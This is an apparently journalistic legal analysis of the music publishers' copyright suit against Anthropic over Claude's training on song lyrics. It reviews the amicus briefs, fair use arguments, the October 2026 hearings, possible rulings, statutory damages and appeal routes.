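The music groups discuss only the fourth factor. They argue that Claude can write the lyrics for thousands of songs in the time a person needs for one, and they support the publishers' claims about diluted royalties and lost training fees. Their best support for the dilution claim is the open wording of the fourth factor, which Chhabria also read broadly. Complete Music Update's *Music industry trade bodies join forces with music publishers* (2026) described the groups as arguing that AI training can never be fair use, but they ask Lee only to rule against Anthropic.

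Their evidence shows little about Claude. They report that Deezer was receiving more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025 and more than 50,000 by November. In a survey for Deezer, 97% of respondents couldn't tell AI music from human music. The groups also cite a report that Suno creates as many songs every two weeks as Spotify has in its entire catalogue. But they don't show that Claude wrote the words of any of these songs. They also say the AI tracks on streaming services could not exist without the "copyrighted recordings" that developers copied, but that would be harm from copying recordings, and *Concord I* is about lyrics.

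The table of AI licensing deals from the book, news and journal groups is more useful. It lists 15 licensees, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which all develop general-purpose models. The publishers' own examples of training licences mostly involve music generators, so the table helps by showing that companies like Anthropic pay for text. One of the table's sources values Meta's deal with News Corp at up to $50 million a year.

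But none of the deals is for lyrics, and many don't seem to be mainly about training. Agence France-Presse's agreement with the French developer Mistral, for example, lets Mistral's chatbot give up-to-date answers about the news. An AI company could need a licence to show customers today's articles and still have a good fair use defence for training on old ones.

The groups' most helpful precedent is *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television programmes and let subscribers search for and watch clips. The Second Circuit considered this at least somewhat transformative, but still rejected fair use because the service took licensing revenue that belonged to Fox. This helps the publishers more than *Texaco*, where the court thought the copying was barely transformative. But TVEyes gave customers the actual clips, so its service is closer to Claude reciting a lyric than to Anthropic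 training on one. The decision also doesn't bind Lee, because it comes from the Second Circuit.

Other parts of the brief matter more to newspapers and book publishers than to this case. The groups cite research showing that language models can store books and reproduce them almost word for word. That supports the argument that a model contains copies, but the music publishers have their own tests with lyrics. The groups also object to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot looks up web pages to answer a question, but *Concord I* is about what Anthropic copied for training and what Claude then produced.

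### Anthropic's allies

CCIA and its partners argue that copyright exists to promote progress, not to protect established businesses. They say developers copy text to find statistical relationships between words, not to read or sell it, and compare this with the copying that courts excused for search engines and Google Books. Their best precedent is *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), which binds Lee. Connectix copied the PlayStation's internal software while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on an ordinary computer. The Ninth Circuit accepted that Sony might lose sales to this "legitimate competitor" but held that the copying was fair use.

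CCIA has a much weaker answer to the evidence that Claude recites lyrics. It argues that supplying existing lyrics can't have been the purpose of training, because an ordinary database could do that with far less computing power. This shows reciting lyrics was not Anthropic's only purpose, but it could still have been one of them, because a general assistant is more useful if it can also answer requests for lyrics.

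Some of CCIA's examples of the benefits of AI also fit this case poorly. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and did not need song lyrics to do it. Claude helped NASA engineers plan a 400-metre route for the Mars rover Perseverance in December 2025. This example is more relevant because it involves the product in this case, but it does not answer the publishers' objection that lyrics contributed nothing to such abilities.

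The Electronic Frontier Foundation compares Claude with the home video recorder. Film studios sued Sony over the recorder, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that recording a programme to watch later was fair use. Video rental then became a business that the studios had not expected. The comparison is weak for training, because Anthropic copied the lyrics itself to build Claude, whereas Sony sold a machine and its customers did the copying. It works a little better for output, because a user who prompts Claude is something like a viewer who presses "record", although Claude has already been trained on the lyrics and Sony's recorder came with no films in it.

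The Foundation does add some points that Anthropic has less reason to emphasise. It says that people who can't hold a brush can describe a picture aloud to an image generator, and that blind people may find an AI summary easier to use than a website. It also says the Copyright Office has registered more than 6,000 works that people made with the help of AI. In a footnote, it suggests that developers' guardrails may be stopping people from making lawful uses of copyrighted material. That suggestion is awkward for Anthropic, which relies on its guardrails as evidence that it did not want Claude to recite lyrics.

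The law professors treat those guardrails differently. They argue that Claude's outputs are separate uses from the training if Anthropic has "reasonable guardrails", and that Lee can't hold Anthropic liable for users' copies now that the publishers have dropped their secondary infringement claims. The second argument assumes that users make the copies, which the two sides dispute. The professors don't discuss the Ninth Circuit's decisions on volitional conduct.

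Chamber of Progress and Engine mainly argue that AI systems use the unprotected factual elements of copyrighted works and not the protected expression, according to a summary of the brief by their law firm, Constantine Cannon. *Sega* is the natural precedent for this argument, but Claude also learned the words of some songs, which is a difficulty for Anthropic's own use of the case as well.

### Does lawful competition count as harm?

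Most new AI lyrics don't infringe any copyright. But the RIAA and the other music groups argue, much as Chhabria did, that Lee must decide whether copying the old songs was fair use, not whether the new lyrics are lawful.

Anthropic's allies reply that nobody can own a genre. The two professors cite *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), in which the Ninth Circuit said that the common building blocks of music belong to everyone. They also cite *Yonay v. Paramount* (2026), about the film *Top Gun: Maverick*. A journalist's article had inspired the first *Top Gun*, but the journalist's heirs lost because the sequel shared only unprotected elements, such as facts and ideas, with the article. Both decisions bind Lee, but they address whether a later work infringed an earlier one, while the music groups' argument is about whether to excuse a separate act of copying.

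*Connectix* and *Sega* are better answers because in both cases the defendant had copied protected material and then competed with its owner. The music groups reply that *Sega* was about computer code, and they quote the trial judge in *Ross*, who refused to apply such cases to AI training for much the same reason.

CCIA raises a harder objection with an example about children's books. Suppose a developer never copied an author's book about a trip to the zoo. If AI helps other people write popular zoo stories, her sales may fall as much as those of an author whose book the developer did copy. CCIA concludes that a theory that doesn't distinguish between these two authors must be wrong. Similarly, a songwriter whose lyrics Anthropic never used could lose as much in streaming royalties as one whose lyrics it did use.

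The example doesn't completely refute the theory, because the model might have learned to write zoo stories only by copying thousands of other books. The copying would then hurt both authors, even though only one could sue. But the example shows that an author's loss may have very little to do with the copying of that author's own book. This is a problem for the publishers, because the statute refers to the market for "the copyrighted work". They could reply that Lee has to consider what would happen if every developer copied every lyric, but neither of the briefs supporting them has evidence of how well a model could write songs without lyrics in its training data.

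The professors also argue that counting lawful songs as harm would violate the First Amendment, because it would penalise speech for its content and for the speaker's decision to use AI. They mention a song that Chief Justice John Roberts's son made with AI. They rely on *Eldred v. Ashcroft* (2003), in which the Supreme Court said copyright law needs no further First Amendment review as long as its "traditional contours" stay the same. They say that accepting the dilution theory would change those contours.

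This is probably the least convincing part of their brief. Accepting the publishers' dilution argument would help make Anthropic liable for copying old songs, but it would not ban new songs or make the people who wrote them pay. Liability might make Claude more expensive or worse at writing lyrics, but that would affect its users only indirectly. An order forbidding Claude to write new lyrics at all would raise a much more serious free speech problem.

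The professors are more persuasive about the facts. They point out that the publishers gave only one example of a popular song made with Claude, a YouTube video with 31,000 views. They also quote Universal's Michael Nash telling investors in March that people had "massively over-extrapolated" the risk of dilution from a few anecdotes. Nash added that AI music made up less than 0.5 per cent of listening on Deezer, which excluded it from the royalty pool.

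Many of the figures on the publishers' side come from Deezer. If Nash was right that Deezer doesn't pay royalties on AI tracks, those tracks can't dilute royalties there, however many people upload, and that damages the publishers' side. His estimate of AI tracks' share of listening is also far below the 3% that the publishers cite, perhaps because the figures come from different dates.

The music groups have two other pieces of evidence. Spotify acknowledged in September 2025 that spam tracks "can dilute the royalty pool", although it was explaining why it had removed millions of them. CISAC, an international confederation of societies that collect royalties for creators, published a study estimating that AI may reduce creators' revenues by 24% within a couple of years. The publishers did not put that study in evidence, and Lee would have reason to be cautious about it if they had, because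 it is a forecast from an organisation whose members would lose the money.

### Could Anthropic have bought licences?

The music groups list training deals between music companies and developers such as Stability AI, Udio and ElevenLabs. The most relevant are the October 2025 agreements in which Sony, Universal and Warner Chappell licensed lyrics to Musixmatch in connection with AI. Musixmatch is a lyrics company, so the agreements don't show what the developer of a general-purpose model would pay, but they are closer to the facts of *Concord I* than licences for music generators are.

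Both groups of publisher-side filers claim more about the size of the AI licensing market than their sources support. The music groups say it could exceed $30 billion by 2034, but the two estimates they cite are "close to $30 billion within a decade" and $23.18 billion by 2034. The Association of American Publishers and its partners cite a third estimate, $2.62 billion in 2024, to show that AI licensing is already earning billions. But these estimates cover AI training datasets in general, and some of that money presumably goes to companies that collect or label data rather than to copyright owners.

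The Electronic Frontier Foundation answers that the market's size doesn't matter, because counting lost training fees would be circular. Its best authority is the Supreme Court's warning about such circularity in *Google v. Oracle*. The music groups reply that the reasoning isn't circular when a market exists. They review six decisions that AI companies often cite and say that none involved an existing market for a transformative use.

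In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher wanted to print small reproductions of concert posters in a history of the Grateful Dead. It asked for a licence, couldn't agree on a price with the owner and printed the posters anyway. The Second Circuit held that the owner could not count the lost fee as harm, because the publisher was using the posters for a transformative purpose. So a lost licence fee may not count as harm even when there is a willing buyer and seller, and the argument about licences again depends on how Judge Lee sees the purpose of the training.

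The book, news and journal groups also say it would be "equally circular" to ignore a market just because it is new. But Alsup and Chhabria had a different reason for refusing to count lost training fees.

The professors argue that Anthropic could not have licensed enough text anyway. They rely on research into scaling laws, which describe how language models improve as developers increase computing power, model size and training data. Jared Kaplan was the lead author of an important 2020 paper on the subject, written at OpenAI. He now works at Anthropic and told Lee that the company had no particular interest in the publishers' lyrics. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained 400 models and concluded that developers had been using too little data. They recommended increasing the data in proportion to model size.

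The same research can help estimate what a developer would lose by leaving text out. According to Kaplan's paper, when data is the limiting factor, a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to *D*<sup>−0.095</sup>, where *D* is the amount of training text. Halving the text would raise the error by about 7%. The lyrics of the 499 songs are probably less than a millionth of Claude's training text, so removing them would raise the error by less than one part in ten million, assuming lyrics are as useful as average text.

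The professors' argument is strong if every copyright owner on the web can insist on a licence, but weak if the question is only whether Anthropic could have done without these songs. The music groups prefer the narrower question, and say Anthropic can leave out any work it cannot or will not license.

### The cost to small developers

The book, news and journal groups argue that licensing helps new companies compete, because it gives them good data without the threat of a lawsuit. The Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks licensing would shut them out. Its main example is Common Crawl, the non-profit web archive that supplied some of Claude's training data. The archive holds more than 9.5 petabytes, and the Foundation cites a study finding that at least 64% of language models published between 2019 and 2023 used it. Common Crawl collected many of the pages more than a decade ago, which makes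 their owners even harder to trace.

The music groups accidentally strengthen this argument. To show that licences are affordable, they point to Anthropic's valuation and to the "trillion-dollar companies" paying for AI development. That is a good answer to Anthropic, but it doesn't show that a startup could afford licences.

The table of licensing deals, which includes smaller companies such as Particle News and Potato, is better evidence for the publishers' side. It shows that a small firm can buy access to particular publications, but not that one could buy enough text to train a competitor to Claude.

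Anthropic's allies don't all have the same interests on licensing. If licences became compulsory in practice, Google and Amazon could afford them much more easily than the startups that Engine represents, and might benefit from having fewer competitors. The large companies still oppose such a requirement, which would be expensive and expose them to claims over models they have already trained.

### Competition with other countries

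The professors say a licensing requirement could "hamstring AI development in the United States", and note that the government considers AI vital to national security. The government made a similar argument in the OpenAI litigation, warning that court-imposed licensing could slow domestic development, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*.

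The music groups answer that paying for lyrics would not stop anyone from developing AI. They quote Chhabria's remark that developers will be "forced to stop" only if they are unwilling to pay. In an earlier brief supporting the injunction, they compared warnings about technological progress to the rhetoric of the file-sharing services Napster and Grokster. The comparison is a bit unfair, because people used those services mainly to copy music and films, while most people use Claude for other things.

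Neither side gives Lee many figures. The professors don't estimate how much licences would cost American developers or how far behind those developers might fall, and the music groups don't name a price at which Anthropic could have licensed the lyrics. Lee could consider national security as a public benefit under *Google v. Oracle*, though it isn't one of the four fair use factors and would be a strange reason to excuse copying pop lyrics in particular.

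The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that courts should reject dilution because new copyright rules for new technology should be left to Congress. This argument also works against Anthropic's side, since anyone who accepts it should hesitate to let a judge create a special exception for an industry because of its strategic importance.

### The incentive to write songs

The music groups quote *Warhol* to argue that licence payments encourage artists to create original works. They expect people to write fewer songs if AI reduces royalties. CCIA and the Electronic Frontier Foundation reply that people who use AI are creators too, and that many also want to earn money from their work. Both cite *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), in which the Supreme Court held that a photographer could be the author of a photograph even though a machine had recorded the image.

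That case supports copyright for songs that people write with Claude's help, but it doesn't resolve the music groups' worry. A songwriter who loses income because AI has made songs abundant may stop writing, even if the people using AI are also authors. It is harder to judge whether the public would end up with better or worse music, and the statute doesn't give Lee a way to measure that.

Anthropic's allies also point to earlier predictions of disaster, by portrait painters about photography, the composer John Philip Sousa about recorded music, and film studios about the video recorder. These examples are a good reason not to believe every forecast of ruin, but they leave out file sharing. American revenue from recorded music fell for more than a decade after Napster appeared in 1999, although file sharing was not the only cause.

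The music groups could have offered better evidence on this question. Four of the eight directly represent songwriters or performers, yet their brief contains no account from a songwriter who lost work to AI or gave up writing because of it. If the publishers filed sworn statements from a few such people as evidence, Lee would learn more about the incentive to write songs than from another comparison with the video recorder.

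## The October 2026 hearings and the rulings open to the judge

Lee has apparently not ruled on the summary judgment motions. By early December 2026, no one seems to have reported a decision or further briefs on them. Press reports of two October hearings are the best public guide to her thinking, because federal courts usually keep transcripts off the internet for 90 days after the court reporter files them.

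### What Lee said in October

The hearing on 21 October lasted all day. EconoTimes reported that it covered both training and the publishers' claim that Claude can produce work that competes with theirs. According to Law360, Lee seemed open to Anthropic's argument that training Claude on lyrics was fair use, and said that AI "mash-ups" of lyrics might be fair use too.

Lee's remark about mash-ups was tentative, but it could still matter. If a reasonable jury could find some mash-ups fair, she has to deny the publishers summary judgment on those. She would need to be much surer to grant Anthropic summary judgment on them.

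Lee also asked how to "slice and dice" the case. She could rule separately on training and output, on each kind of output, or on each version of Claude. She could also give different answers for different songs.

The hearing on 30 October went worse for Anthropic. PayAuthors had listed that date for the remaining motions about expert witnesses, but Lee returned to fair use. Law360 reported that she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output.

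Lee may have been reacting to how Anthropic's account of the output changes with the question. On infringement, Anthropic says that users make the copies, and on the purpose of training, it says its guardrails show that it never wanted Claude to recite lyrics. These positions are compatible, but neither explains why a particular output would be fair use if Lee decided that Anthropic had made it.

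Lee's concern about categories is a problem for both sides. The publishers have to identify the outputs that infringe, and Anthropic has to justify any it claims are fair use. A complete lyric requested by name, a lyric that appeared unprompted in a "new" song, a mash-up and a wholly original song each need a different analysis. Unless she knows which outputs belong in which category, she can't tell what a ruling on "output" would cover.

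### How well hearings predict rulings

Judges often ask hard questions about the argument they favour, to check whether it will survive an appeal. Their remarks at earlier hearings on AI training were sometimes a good guide to the eventual ruling and sometimes misleading.

At the *Bartz* hearing in May 2025, Alsup said he was inclined to find that Anthropic had broken the law by initially copying pirated books, but that its later use of them for training was fair. Bloomberg Government's *Judge Hints Anthropic's AI Training on Books Is Fair Use* (2025) also quotes his warning: "Sometimes I say that and change my mind." A month later, he ruled largely as he had suggested.

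Chhabria's remarks at the *Kadrey* hearing, three weeks before Alsup's, were misleading about how he would rule. He told Meta's lawyers that he did not understand how it could be fair use to build a product that might obliterate the market for an author's work. He then ruled for Meta because the authors had not proved that harm.

Lee's own record is also a reason for caution. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024) reports that she spent four hours in November 2024 questioning both sides about fair use and the proposed injunction. Four months later, she refused the injunction without deciding whether the training was fair use.

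Unlike Alsup, Lee apparently did not tell the lawyers which result she was leaning towards, and a reporter's impression that she seemed "open" to an argument is weaker evidence of how she will rule. But she was receptive to Anthropic on training and frustrated about output, so a split decision looks somewhat more likely than a complete win for either side.

Judge Lee may not rule until 2027. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) assumed a gap of about two months between hearing and decision, as in *Kadrey*, which would put the ruling around 21 December. If Lee takes as long as she did over the injunction, the ruling will come in late February. Federal judges also have to report motions pending for more than six months, and the next report covers those still undecided on 31 March 2027. Judge Charles Breyer, who has the Mosaic case, was also due to hear fair use arguments on 30 October, so he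 might rule before Lee.

### A complete win for Anthropic

To rule entirely for Anthropic, Lee would have to find that the training was fair use, that Anthropic is not liable for any of the output, and that the claim about copyright management information fails.

To grant Anthropic's motion on training, the judge would have to accept that teaching a model language is a very different purpose from supplying lyrics. She would also have to find the evidence of market harm so weak that no reasonable jury could let it change the result. Because the motion is Anthropic's, she would have to read ambiguous evidence in the publishers' favour. For instance, she would assume that Mann may have been talking about lyrics when he testified that some content was "worth memorizing".

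It would be much harder for Lee to find that all the output was fair use, because a complete lyric serves the same purpose whether it comes from Claude or a licensed website. Anthropic could win on output more easily by persuading her that users make the copies. She would then not need to consider fair use for output, but she would have to apply that reasoning even to users who asked for a new song and received an existing one.

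Anthropic's defense against the copyright management information claim grew stronger on 16 September, when the Ninth Circuit, in *Doe v. GitHub*, affirmed the dismissal of claims that an AI coding model had removed such information from programmers' work. Anthropic told Lee about the decision the next day, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026). A finding that the training was fair use could also end the claim, as it did in *Kadrey*.

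A complete win for Anthropic would end *Concord I* in the trial court. It would also make the training claims in *Concord II* and the BMG suit hard to win before the same judge, although the allegations about torrenting would remain.

### A split between training and output

Lee could decide that the training was fair use but that Anthropic infringed some of the songs through Claude's output. To do so, she would have to treat training and output as separate uses, and find that Anthropic caused at least some of the copies in the output and has no fair use defence for them.

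The publishers' win could cover all 499 songs if the judge included lyrics that users requested by name, but perhaps only a few dozen if she included only lyrics that no user requested. With 50 songs, for example, the statutory damages would be between $37,500 and $7.5 million.

The principle would matter more to other developers than the money. They could argue that they may train on lyrics without a licence as long as they stop their models from reproducing the lyrics, which would make good filters very valuable. Publishers would find it harder to sell training licences but could still charge companies that want to display lyrics.

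This result fits Lee's remarks best, but she might need a trial to reach all of it. If the categories of output are still unclear, she could rule for Anthropic on training and leave the questions about output to a jury.

Lee could also split the opposite way, finding that the training was not fair use but that users made the copies in the output. The publishers would then lose a large part of their argument, but they would lose no statutory damages on any song they proved Anthropic had copied in training, because the law allows only one award per work.

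### A complete win for the publishers

The publishers need Lee to find that Anthropic copied all 499 songs in both training and output, and that neither use was fair. According to Williams in *AI Litigation Tracker*, they argued in August that every fair use factor favours them and that lyrics in a training set are useful only for generating lyrics. If the second argument is right, Anthropic can't separate the purpose of the training from the output, and the training looks much less transformative.

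The claim is probably too strong, since a model can also learn ordinary language from lyrics. But Anthropic has the burden of proof and doesn't seem to have tested what the lyrics contributed.

To rule for the publishers on training, Lee would have to conclude that Anthropic could not establish fair use even if she read the evidence in its favour. She would also have to explain why she disagreed with two judges in her district who found similar training fair. The publishers say one difference is that the authors in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* showed no infringing output, as PayAuthors reported. Lee could also rely on the licensing deals that music companies have signed since those rulings.

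Even then, a jury would probably still have to decide the damages and whether the infringement was wilful.

### A trial on disputed facts

Lee may find that some factual disputes have to go to trial. The sides disagree about when Anthropic introduced its guardrails and how much licensing income Claude has cost the publishers. They may also disagree about why reviewers preferred answers with accurate lyrics during fine-tuning.

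The Supreme Court held in *Google v. Oracle* that jurors can decide the underlying facts of a fair use dispute, but the judge decides whether those facts amount to fair use. If the parties agree about what Anthropic did and disagree only about whether it was fair use, Lee can decide now, without a jury. If they disagree about the facts, she could ask jurors specific questions, such as whether Anthropic trained Claude to recite lyrics, and then apply the four fair use factors to their answers.

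Judge Lee could also shorten the trial by declaring particular facts settled, which Rule 56 allows when a judge refuses full summary judgment. She could find, for example, that the publishers own most of the songs and that Anthropic trained Claude on a specified number of them.

A trial would come in 2027 at the earliest. Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025) had mentioned September 2026 as a possible trial date, but the pause in the spring delayed the summary judgment hearing beyond that month.

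### What Anthropic might have to pay

A copyright owner who wins can choose either statutory damages or its actual losses plus any profits the infringer made from the infringement. The publishers would probably choose statutory damages, because they would struggle to prove either losses or profits. They have named no lost licence, and Anthropic earns its money from a product with many uses besides lyrics.

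The ordinary range is $750 to $30,000 per work, and wilful infringement raises the maximum to $150,000.

| Award per work | 499 works in *Concord I* | 20,517 works in *Concord II* |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $374,250 | about $15.4 million |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $14.97 million | about $616 million |
| $150,000, the maximum for wilful infringement | $74.85 million | about $3.08 billion |

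The highest award is 200 times the ordinary minimum, so the number of songs is a poor predictor of what Anthropic would pay. The Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures Television* (1998) that either side can demand that a jury set the amount. The trial judge in that case had refused the defendant's request for a jury and awarded $8.8 million. After the ruling, a jury awarded $31.7 million.

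Past awards have varied widely. In the *Zillow* litigation, the photography company eventually received $800 for most of its pictures and $200 for the rest, the lower amount being available when infringers had no reason to think they were infringing. In 2019 a Virginia jury awarded music companies $1 billion against the internet provider Cox, or about $99,830 for each of 10,017 works, but an appeals court later threw out the award. An award for 499 songs would be about $400,000 at $800 each and nearly $50 million at the Cox jury's rate.

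Wilfulness would therefore be one of the main issues at a trial on damages. In the Ninth Circuit, an infringer acts wilfully if it knows that it is infringing, recklessly disregards the owner's rights, or deliberately avoids learning about them. Anthropic told prospective investors in October that courts had not authoritatively resolved how copyright applies to AI training, and that it believed in good faith that its conduct was fair use, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026).

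A statement in a 2026 share prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic believed when it trained the early versions of Claude. The *Bartz* and *Kadrey* rulings help Anthropic more. They came after the training in *Concord I*, but it is hard to call a legal position reckless when two federal judges have accepted a very similar one. Anthropic's defence is weaker for Claude's output, because Amodei testified that it is illegal for a model to reproduce copyrighted text word for word. The publishers would probably point out that Claude allegedly kept reciting lyrics after they sued, and Anthropic could answer that it was trying to stop this.

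Registration dates could also reduce the totals. An owner generally can't get statutory damages for infringement that began before the work was registered, unless the registration came within three months of publication. Publishers registered many famous songs decades ago, so this rule may not exclude many of the 499 songs, but late registrations are more likely in a list of more than 20,000.

The law also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work. In *Concord II* the publishers allege that Anthropic torrented books of lyrics and sheet music, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers file a second suit against Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic could argue that a songbook of 100 songs counts as one work, which would cut the maximum award for that book from $15 million to $150,000. But the Ninth Circuit asks whether each item has independent economic value, and in the *Zillow* litigation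 it allowed a separate award for each photograph. Publishers license songs one at a time, so they probably have the better argument.

Lee could also order the losing side to pay the winner's legal fees. After more than three years of litigation, those fees could easily exceed a low award of damages. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that the judge who approved the *Bartz* settlement set aside about $101.5 million for the authors' lawyers. That is more than the maximum statutory damages in *Concord I*, but class-action lawyers are usually paid from the settlement rather than by the hour.

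Anthropic could afford even the maximum damages of $74.85 million in *Concord I*, which is about two days' revenue at the annual rate of nearly $14 billion that the publishers cited in March. The $3.08 billion maximum in *Concord II* is about 80 days' revenue. The greater risk for Anthropic in *Concord I* is a ruling that owners of other works could cite against it.

### What an injunction could add

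Under the Supreme Court's decision in *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the publishers could get a permanent injunction only by showing that they had suffered irreparable harm and that money could not make up for it. Lee would also have to consider the hardship to each side and the public interest.

Her 2025 ruling shows how difficult this could be for training. She reasoned that if other AI developers were buying licences, "any harm arising from the emerging AI licensing market would be compensable", as Music Business Worldwide quoted her. Evidence of a market for training licences therefore strengthens the publishers' argument about market harm, but also makes it easier for Anthropic to say that a payment would be enough.

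Lee worried in 2025 that the injunction might cover hundreds of thousands of songs. A narrower request, limited to the 499 works in suit, would avoid that problem because the order could list every song it covered. Anthropic could then search its training data for those lyrics and delete close matches, but someone would still have to decide what to do about a forum post that quotes two lines of a chorus. Removing the songs would do little for the publishers' bargaining position if Anthropic could keep training on the rest of their catalogues.

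Anthropic has already agreed to keep its guardrails on Claude's output while the case continues. At the November 2024 hearing, the publishers accepted the existing guardrails but feared that Anthropic would weaken them in new versions of Claude, so Lee suggested that the agreement refer to their "effectiveness", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024). A permanent injunction could keep the guardrails in place after the case ends, and Lee could punish violations as contempt of court. She would need a way to measure effectiveness, such as a fixed set of prompts that Anthropic runs on each new model.

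The Copyright Act also allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies and of equipment used to make them. If Lee decided that Claude's weights contain copies of the lyrics, the publishers could ask her to order Anthropic to destroy the models. That would be an extreme remedy for copying 499 songs, because people use the models for many other purposes. It might also have little practical effect, because the newer models are mostly at issue in *Concord II*.

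### The route to the Ninth Circuit

How soon the losing side can appeal depends on how much of the case Lee decides. A party usually has to wait for a final judgment, which resolves every claim. If Anthropic won on everything, the publishers could appeal within 30 days of the judgment. If Lee split the case or sent part of it to trial, both sides would normally have to wait until after the trial.

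A party can appeal immediately, however, if the judge grants or refuses an injunction. Lee could also enter a separate final judgment on one claim, or certify an important legal question for an early appeal, though the Ninth Circuit could decline to hear it. Bibas certified such an appeal in *Ross*, and the Third Circuit ruled about 19 months after his decision. At that pace, if Lee ruled in February 2027, the Ninth Circuit would rule in autumn 2028.

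Chhabria recently refused to allow an early appeal in *Kadrey*. The authors wanted the Ninth Circuit to decide whether pirating a work for training infringes copyright even if the training itself is fair use. Chhabria thought the question was difficult but said a final judgment was not far off, according to Williams in an earlier issue of *AI Litigation Tracker*.

The type of ruling would also affect how closely the Ninth Circuit reviewed it. Appeals judges review a summary judgment without deferring to the trial judge, but they are much more reluctant to set aside a jury's findings of fact. A jury's finding on whether Anthropic trained Claude to supply lyrics would therefore be harder to overturn than the same conclusion from Lee on summary judgment.

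The parties in *Concord I* could still settle before an appeal, as Anthropic and the authors did in *Bartz*. If they don't, *Kadrey* might reach the Ninth Circuit first, and that court's decision on fair use would bind Judge Lee in whatever remained of the lyrics cases.
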